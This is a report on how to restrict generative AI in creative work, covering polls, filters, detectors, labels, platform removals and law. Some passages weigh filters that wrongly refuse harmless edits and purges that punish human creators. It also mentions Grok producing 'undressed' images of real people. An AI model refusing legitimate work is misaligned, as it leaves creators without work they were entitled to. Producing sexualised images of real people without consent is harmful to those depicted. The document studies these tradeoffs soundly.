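An AI novel takes sales from other novelists only when readers choose it, so a filter can't remove that harm without also removing the benefit to those readers. Deleting the AI novels that hardly anyone buys would save readers search time and lose little, but it would return very few sales to other authors. Labels would help readers who want only human-written books, but not novelists whose readers don't mind AI.

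The positions conflict here. Someone adding up harms and benefits would allow the books if the total were positive. A defender of free expression would allow them even if the total were slightly negative, because taking sales from a competitor isn't normally a wrong. The argument from abuse doesn't apply unless a book impersonates a real author or injures someone in another way. Artists would object even if the total were positive, since part of the AI novelists' $150,000 came from people whose work may have trained the tool. Better data would settle whether the total is positive, but not who should bear the $100,000 loss.

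### Public opinion in 2026

Polls sponsored by groups on both sides have found large majorities in favor of their causes. In March, Savanta surveyed 2,204 UK adults for the IWF. It found that 82% wanted government regulation to make AI "safe by design and futureproofed from causing harm", and 78% wanted companies to be required to test AI for harms before release. In FIRE's *National Speech Index* (2026), 92% of 1,000 Americans surveyed in January said it was important for governments to protect free speech when regulating the use of AI to express ideas.

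The same person could easily agree with both, because neither question mentions a downside. The IWF's description of its poll doesn't mention harmless pictures that a safe system might refuse, and FIRE's question doesn't mention victims. FIRE's 92% also includes 32% who chose only "somewhat important", on a scale with three positive answers and two negative ones. In another FIRE question, 68% were at least somewhat concerned about laws that would "overly restrict" AI instead of holding people accountable for harm, but the word "overly" makes it hard to be unconcerned.

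Opinion is much more divided when people have to choose. In a survey described by FIRE, 47% put free speech in politics first even if that meant tolerating some deceptive content, while 41% thought protecting people from misinformation was more important. General support for free speech also doesn't extend to every use of AI. Reason, a libertarian magazine, reports a survey in which only 21.5% of Americans would tolerate sensitive AI content such as deepfakes of politicians.

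Americans are more pessimistic about AI's effect on society than about its effect on themselves. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026) surveyed 5,119 Americans in February. 40% expected AI's effect on society over the next 20 years to be negative, and 16% expected it to be positive. For the effect on themselves, the figures were 31% and 23%.

In Pew Research Center's *Americans more likely to say chatbots help rather than hurt their productivity* (2026), 43% of chatbot users said chatbots helped their creativity and 22% said chatbots hurt it. Those groups make up 21% and 11% of all adults, half of whom don't use chatbots. Kennedy, Yam and colleagues found nearly the opposite in an earlier Pew survey, which asked both users and non-users how AI would affect people in general in the future. In that survey, 53% said AI would worsen people's ability to think creatively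 and 16% said it would improve it.

Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* reports that nearly four in ten Americans now think AI does more harm than good, up from 31% a year earlier. According to Gallup (2026), which ran the survey with Bentley University, attitudes had improved for two years before that. The question covers AI as a whole, including its effects on jobs, so the results don't show how people view creative tools in particular.

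People distinguish sharply between uses of AI when polls ask about them separately. YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026) asked Americans in April what AI tools should be allowed to do and which uses were acceptable in film-making.

| Use of AI | Allowed or acceptable | Not allowed or unacceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Sexually explicit content of real adults without consent | 4% | 88% |
| "Undressed" images of real adults, in underwear or bikinis | 11% | 76% |
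| Realistic images of public figures | 21% | 59% |
| Replacing all the actors in a film | 14% | 71% |
| Writing a film script | 33% | 50% |
| Generating visual effects | 63% | 22% |
| Translating subtitles | 65% | 22% |

Opposition to "undressed" images of adults fell from 80% in January, during the Grok episode, to 76% in April. The drop could be due to chance, since only about 720 people answered that question in April. The question doesn't mention consent, so some respondents may have been objecting even to images that people make of themselves.

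Gallup's *Americans Aren't Sold on Businesses Using AI in Advertising* (2026) found a similar pattern. If businesses disclosed their use of AI, 75% of Americans accepted it for brainstorming or early drafts of adverts, but 62% rejected AI-made people or voices. Much of the public therefore seems to object more to AI replacing or misusing people than to AI helping them.

These answers don't show how much creative use people would give up to prevent abuse. Pollsters could ask directly, for example, whether respondents would accept a filter that stopped most fake nudes but wrongly refused one in 200 of their own harmless edits. The results would show whether the public accepts that tradeoff, but they wouldn't settle what victims or speakers are owed as a matter of right.

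## Choosing restrictions and checking their cost to creators

Restrictions can apply inside the tool, on sites that host models, through labels on finished work, on the platforms that publish and pay for it, or through the courts. Early restrictions can prevent harm but depend on guessing what a user intends, while later ones deal with real cases, usually after somebody has been hurt.

### Safeguards in the tool

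Safeguards inside hosted tools are most justified for sexual images of real people, because classmates who have seen a picture will still remember it after it is deleted. At the error rates in OpenAI's tests, a photo editor could block about 97% of attempts to make these images while refusing fewer than one in 200 legitimate edits.

The same filter stops almost no slop, because a request for a kitten video looks the same whether the user wants one clip or 500. A daily cap on output would slow bulk producers, but it would also hinder an animator who needs hundreds of frames for one short film.

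Safeguards also have to target the harm they are meant to prevent. X first limited Grok's image editing to paying users, but whether a user pays has nothing to do with whether the person in the photograph agreed to the edit.

Safeguards against child abuse images are particularly hard to test, because making such an image is a crime even for someone checking a safeguard. In November 2025 the British government proposed letting approved testers, including AI companies and child-protection bodies, check whether models can produce these images.

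### Rules for sites that host models

Nobody can add a filter to an open-weight model that is already on someone's computer, so the remaining option is to limit what people can easily download. Banning Civitai's most prolific uploader of celebrity model variants would have removed under 3% of the variants that Hawkins and colleagues counted, so a site needs a rule about the variants themselves.

Civitai banned all model variants of real people in May 2025. By July, 404 Media had found more than 5,000 of them that users had re-uploaded to Hugging Face, another large model-sharing site. That is about a seventh of the earlier Civitai count, so the ban may have made most of these variants harder to find. Nobody knows how many people kept copies or traded them privately.

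A hosting ban also stops an actor from sharing a variant of their own face, and it hinders satirists who draw politicians. A site could let the actor share it by accepting variants with a signed release, as the stock-image site Goldberg and Lam studied does for pictures of people. But a politician is unlikely to sign a release for a satirist, so a site that wants to protect satire needs a separate exception for public figures in non-sexual work.

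### How often a detector accuses the wrong person

Restrictions on finished work often depend on knowing whether AI made it. The correction for detector errors can fix an estimated total, but it can't identify which creators a platform has wrongly accused.

Suppose a site receives 1,000 works, 100 of them AI-made. A detector with 90% sensitivity and a 5% false-positive rate flags 90 of the AI works and 45 of the 900 human ones, so a third of the 135 flagged works are human-made.

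The share of wrong accusations depends heavily on how common AI work is.

| AI works among 1,000 | AI works flagged | Human works flagged | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | About 50 | 85% |
| 100 | 90 | 45 | 33% |
| 500 | 450 | 25 | 5% |

A detector that works tolerably on a site full of AI uploads could therefore work very badly on a small poetry forum. If a tenth of works are AI-made, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.5% for only 5% of flags to be wrong.

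Prolific creators face more risk because each upload could be falsely flagged. If errors were independent, someone who posted 20 human-made works would have a 64% chance of at least one false flag. A site that acted only after five flags in 20 works would wrongly punish about one such creator in 400, while still catching nearly everyone whose work was all AI-made.

But errors usually aren't independent. A detector that mistakes one writer's formal style for AI will probably make the same mistake next week. For the same reason, a second detector helps less than it seems to. Requiring both to flag a work would cut the 45 false flags to about two if their errors were unrelated, but would leave 22 or 23 if the second detector repeated half of the first one's errors.

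The acceptable error rate also depends on the penalty. It should be lower for account closures, which can end a business, than for labels that a creator can remove in a minute.

### Labels and provenance marks

Labels are most useful against deception. They could help people who would otherwise mistake a fake news clip for a real recording, and readers who want only human-written novels. They do very little for a person depicted in a fake nude.

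Since 2024 YouTube has labelled videos whose creators disclose AI use. According to YouTube's *Improving AI labels for viewers and creators* (2026), the company began adding labels itself in May 2026 if its systems detected significant photorealistic AI content and the creator hadn't said whether they used AI. The label appears below a long video or on top of a short one. For animated, unrealistic or slightly altered material, viewers have to open the description to see the disclosure.

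A creator who thinks YouTube has labeled a video by mistake can change the disclosure. The label is permanent if the video came from YouTube's own AI tools, or if the file contains C2PA metadata (a signed record of how a file was made) showing that it was fully AI-generated. The option to change the disclosure gives human creators an easy remedy, but it may also let someone remove an accurate label from a fake made with another company's tool.

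YouTube says a label alone doesn't affect whether it recommends a video or lets it earn money. A wrong label therefore brings a smaller penalty from YouTube, though viewers may still skip the video.

Platforms leave much AI-generated content unlabeled. *Unspectacular Feed* cites an audit of Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube by Rijsbosch and colleagues, who uploaded files carrying standard marks of AI origin. The platforms labeled only 61% of these files and commonly stripped the marks after upload. Only 33% of the deepfakes that experts had identified in high-risk subjects had a platform label. The 61% figure is more worrying because those files still carried the marks when the platforms received them. Taking a screenshot can also produce a copy without the metadata.

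People draw conclusions from missing labels. *Unspectacular Feed* describes an experiment by Höltervennhoff and colleagues in which labels made participants less likely to believe false claims illustrated with AI images. But the labels also made them more likely to believe false claims illustrated with human-made images, and more sceptical of true claims illustrated with labelled AI images. A charity that illustrates a true report with an AI drawing to protect a victim's identity could therefore lose credibility if the drawing is labelled.

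Labels that warn people that content might be misleading may work better than labels that only disclose that AI was used. In research by Wittenberg and colleagues that the same paper summarises, both kinds reduced belief in misleading posts, but AI-disclosure labels had little effect on whether people intended to engage with the posts. The warnings were better at discouraging sharing. But somebody has to decide whether each claim is misleading, which takes far more work than detecting AI.

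### Why disclosure penalises honest users

The experiments on labelled work found that creators who disclose AI use lose some trust, but those who hide it can often avoid this loss. Suppose disclosure reduces a creator's views by 10% each time, and the platform catches one concealed use in three. Creators who disclose will then lose fewer views on average only if getting caught reduces views by more than 30%. If the platform just adds the missing label when it catches someone, creators lose fewer views by hiding their AI use.

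Some rules make this worse. Cubebrush, a marketplace for digital art resources, allows AI work only if the seller labels it, but hides labelled work from search and its storefronts. Sellers who follow the rule are therefore much harder to find than those who lie and haven't been caught.

The backlash against Hank Green shows that even a little AI use can cause trouble. Cobb reports that fans suspected Green of using an AI-written script because he said "I appreciate the pushback", a phrase common in chatbot replies, in an August 2026 video about human language. Green admitted only to using AI for research and posted a long explanation on Reddit within days.

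The phrase was very weak evidence, since people used it before chatbots did and may also have picked it up from chatbots. Green's answer mattered more for other creators. The admission covered much less than the accusation, and the fans could hardly have discovered the research themselves. Another creator watching this might reasonably decide to admit nothing.

Some creators don't think of their work as AI use. For *Unspectacular Feed*, researchers interviewed two creators and four viewers before building a disclosure tool. One creator had used AI to extend magazine images to fit a layout, and didn't disclose it because it seemed like minor editing. The other described the backlash against an animator who had used AI only to adjust colours. Two people can't show how common such worries are, but both cases suggest that a single "made with AI" label covers too many kinds of use.

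The tool lets creators say which parts of an image AI changed, how and why. Fifteen creators then tried it, and 15 viewers assessed posts that used it. The creators said it helped them explain their decisions precisely. Viewers used the details, but approving of a creator's disclosure didn't reliably make them trust the image. One of the creators interviewed earlier regarded prompts as private creative work, so requiring a complete record would make creators with that view reveal work they consider private.

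A platform can reduce the penalty by asking creators to disclose only AI use that could mislead the audience. A viewer has good reason to know that a flood shown in a video never happened, but much less reason to know that software corrected the colours in a cartoon.

### Removing channels and cutting off income

Removal takes down slop that a label would leave up. *YouTube's AI slop purge is punishing the human creators* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in January YouTube acted against 16 channels with a combined 35 million subscribers and 4.7 billion views. IBTimes UK's *Is YouTube Finally Cracking Down on AI?* adds that YouTube closed 11 of them and removed the content of the other five. A spokesperson said YouTube had terminated several channels for breaking its spam policies.

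Tubefilter's *YouTube has banned some slop channels* (2026), citing the video-editing company Kapwing, reports that at least 18 channels were deleted or emptied. One of them, which posted low-quality videos based on the cartoon *Dragon Ball*, had more than 1.2 billion views.

The 4.7 billion views came before the removal, so they measure how popular the channels were, not how much harm the removal prevented. Viewers may have moved to similar channels, several of which stayed in Tubefilter's global top 50. It would be better to compare the share of viewing time that went to slop before and after January.

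Some human creators say YouTube's wider campaign against slop has hurt them too. Constantin reports complaints that the recommendation system now favours visible hosts and treats a missing face as a sign of AI, although faceless channels, whose makers never appear on camera, have existed for years. YouTube is also testing a survey that asks viewers to rate AI slop on a five-point scale, which is a poor way to identify AI because people are bad at recognising it without a label.

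The complaints are plausible but don't show how many creators lost views, or why. A channel can decline because its audience got bored. YouTube could check by comparing how recommendations changed for human-made channels that predate the campaign, with and without a visible host.

Bulk removal makes errors harder to spot. Google researchers have described a system that looks for coordinated groups of spam channels instead of judging videos one by one. The system closed 50,000 groups containing 130,000 channels on a "major online video platform", according to Outlook Respawn's *Google AI spam system terminated 130K channels in six months*. Google has not confirmed that the platform is YouTube. Inside the Creator Economy's *The slop purge has arrived* reports that less than 1% of these decisions were overturned.

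That figure counts only people who appealed and won, so it can understate the error rate. Suppose the system wrongly closed 2,500 groups, or 5%. If 40% of their owners appealed and half of those won, the platform would reverse 500 closures, or 1%. *Inside the Creator Economy* points out that legitimate studios are at particular risk because they share templates and upload schedules across channels, much as spam networks do.

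Creator Handbook's *YouTube addresses AI moderation concerns after reporting 12 million channel terminations* reports that creators can appeal after YouTube closes a channel, and that human reviewers take part. To find its error rate, a platform would need people to review a random sample of closures, including those nobody appealed.

Demonetisation is a milder penalty that stops a channel from earning advertising money but leaves its videos online. It works well against slop because bulk producers depend on small payments for many clips. It does much less against scammers who make their money from fake investments.

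Tubefilter's *YouTube clarifies that creators can’t monetize “generic or repetitive content”* (2026) describes three categories of video that YouTube set out in July, as a clarification of existing rules:

- **Generic or repetitive content**, such as templated stories or slideshows with little variation or commentary.
- **Unsatisfying or off-putting content**, such as repeated scenes of animals in distress, or AI clips stitched together to shock viewers.
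- **AI personas on sensitive topics**, such as an AI "doctor" recommending remedies or an AI "lawyer" giving legal advice.

The first two categories mostly concern faults in the video, whoever made it, so applying them doesn't require an AI detector. It still requires judgement, because a language teacher might use the same template for 300 good lessons, and a surreal horror film may have disturbing scenes and no clear story. YouTube advises creators to add their own "spin", but they have to guess how much is enough.

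The rule on personas is much easier to apply. A creator can keep the AI presenter and talk about films, or give the medical advice themselves. But the rule doesn't cover human quacks, who can cause the same harm.

YouTube also offers a remedy for creators whose faces appear in scams. According to Axios' *YouTube expands likeness detection to all creators* (2025), creators can upload an image of their face, have YouTube look for matches and request the removal of deepfakes. In September 2025 the company said it would extend this over the following months to everyone in its Partner Program, which shares revenue with creators. Creators have to give YouTube a picture of their face and deal with each match, and YouTube still has to distinguish impersonation from parody.

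### How artists respond when platforms permit or ban AI

A platform's rules about AI can change what human artists do even if the rules don't apply to their own work. In *Generative AI, Platform Stances, and Content Creator Behavior*, Huang, Fu and Ghose studied two Chinese art sites that took opposite positions on AI. Graffiti Kingdom banned AI-made pictures on 22 February 2023. Lofter launched an AI generator for profile pictures on 6 March and withdrew it two days later after protests.

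The researchers compared artists at the same stage of membership. For example, they compared artists who were in their 20th month on Lofter when the generator launched with earlier members during their own 20th month, before the launch. After the launch, artists posted less on Lofter and slightly more on Graffiti Kingdom.

The size and duration of these changes are less certain. Marketing Science Institute's *Adopt AI Too Fast, Lose Your Best Creators* (2026), a summary of a presentation by Fu, reports a drop of more than 15% on Lofter and an increase on Graffiti Kingdom that lasted about two months. A version of the analysis that follows artists for six months found a drop of 7% to 11%, and an increase of 2% to 3% that persisted into the sixth month. The longer version had to use a different set of comparison artists.

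These percentages measure changes in an artist's monthly number of works plus one, because the researchers added one to handle months when an artist posts nothing. For someone who normally posts one picture a month, a 10% fall takes this figure from 2 to 1.8, so uploads fall from 1 to 0.8, or by 20%. The real drop in uploads was therefore probably larger than the published one.

Because the comparison artists reached the same stage earlier, another change in early 2023 could have affected the results. China had just ended its pandemic restrictions, so people may have spent less time drawing at home. But this explanation would also have to account for uploads falling on one site and rising on the other. Comparing artists with their own activity a year earlier gave results in the same directions.

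Artists cut back most on posting to Lofter if they were popular, also posted on other sites, or disliked AI. Some of them may have just posted elsewhere, as the DeviantArt members Lin studied seem to have done, so the public may still have been able to see the pictures that Lofter lost.

Lofter had said it didn't train the generator on users' work, and it removed the tool almost at once, but neither step brought the artists back. According to the Marketing Science Institute, only 7% of the complaints Fu's team analysed were about how the tool worked. The main worries were replacement by AI, low quality and copyright.

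A platform that wants to keep human artists therefore has some reason to restrict AI, but in the study, the loss from launching a generator was much larger than the gain from a ban. The study also didn't measure what people who made good work with AI lost under the ban. Sites can choose narrower restrictions. Newgrounds, an American site for art and games, bans AI-generated art but allows some minor uses if they are disclosed, such as an AI background behind a human-drawn character. Pixiv allows AI pictures but lets users filter them out and ranks them separately.

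### What the law covers

The US Take It Down Act, signed in May 2025, makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, including realistic AI fakes. Threatening to publish them can also be a crime. Since 19 May 2026, platforms built around users' posts have had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies.

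The Act applies only to images that show nudity, sexual fluids or sexual conduct, so it doesn't cover most of the bikini pictures that Grok posted. It prohibits only publishing and threats, so making a fake of an adult and keeping it private isn't an offence. Victims who never learn that an image exists can't ask anyone to remove it.

The harm to creators comes from the 48-hour limit. A platform that misses the deadline risks action by the FTC, but it is protected from lawsuits over lawful material it deletes in good faith. Deletion is therefore safer for the platform in doubtful cases, so a false complaint could take down an artist's nude study or a news photograph. The Act doesn't require platforms to let the uploader appeal.

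British law applies at an earlier stage, when the image is made. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 made it an offence to create, or ask someone to create, a fake intimate image of an adult without their consent. The offence came into force in February 2026 and also covers images of people in only their underwear. The government's Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in February 2025, proposed making it a crime to possess, make or supply AI tools designed to produce child abuse images, with up to five years in prison.

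An offence that covers only tools made for abuse hardly burdens legitimate artists, because ordinary image generators, or versions adapted for watercolours, weren't made for that purpose. For the same reason, it doesn't stop offenders from misusing an ordinary generator, though other offences still cover the images themselves.

Milmo (2026) reports in *Rapid rise in AI-generated child abuse content, warns watchdog* that more abuse images are being found and that campaigners warn regulation is struggling to keep up. The rise is a poor test of laws against such images, because it doesn't measure how many offenders would have made without those laws.

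The European Union's AI Act deals with deception more than abuse. Companies must put machine-readable marks on AI output, except for standard editing that doesn't substantially alter the material. People who publish deepfakes professionally must disclose them, and the Act's definition of a deepfake covers realistic fake places and events as well as people. AI-written text on matters of public interest also needs disclosure, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

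Makers of evidently artistic, satirical or fictional work must still disclose a deepfake, but they can do so in a way that doesn't spoil the work, such as in a film's credits. A film-maker therefore doesn't have to put a warning over every scene, although a clip taken from the film and reposted may lose the disclosure.

The Act originally set these duties to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving generators already on the market more time to add the marks, so anyone checking an existing tool will need the deadline from the amended text.

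American courts have been much less willing to accept compulsory labels on satire. In *Kohls v. Bonta*, Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody advert imitating Kamala Harris's voice, challenged two Californian laws on election deepfakes. One allowed lawsuits over deceptive election content and exempted satire only if it carried a label at least as large as any other text on screen. In 2024, the judge noted that such a label would fill the whole screen in Kohls's advert.

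In August 2025 the judge struck down that law for violating the right to free speech. The other law required large platforms to remove or label deceptive election content, and the judge found that it conflicted with federal protection for sites that host users' posts. Both decisions came from one federal trial court, so they don't bind courts in other states. They also don't protect fraud or fake nudes, where the law targets a more specific injury.

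### A checklist for a proposed rule

1. **Is the harm separable?** Check whether the rule can target the injury itself, such as a sexual image of a real person, and leave most other AI work alone.
2. **How many errors will there be?** Multiply the error rates by the number of harmful and legitimate works, and count the creators affected as well as the works. Use error rates from the kind of material the rule will cover.
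3. **Who can appeal?** A creator should learn what triggered the decision and be able to reach a person before losing an income. Victims also need a way to challenge a platform that refuses to remove an image.
4. **What result would show that the rule works?** Choose it before the rule starts. For a filter on fake nudes, that could be fewer victims in repeated surveys, with wrongful refusals below a stated limit. The number of blocked requests won't do, because it also rises when more people attempt abuse.
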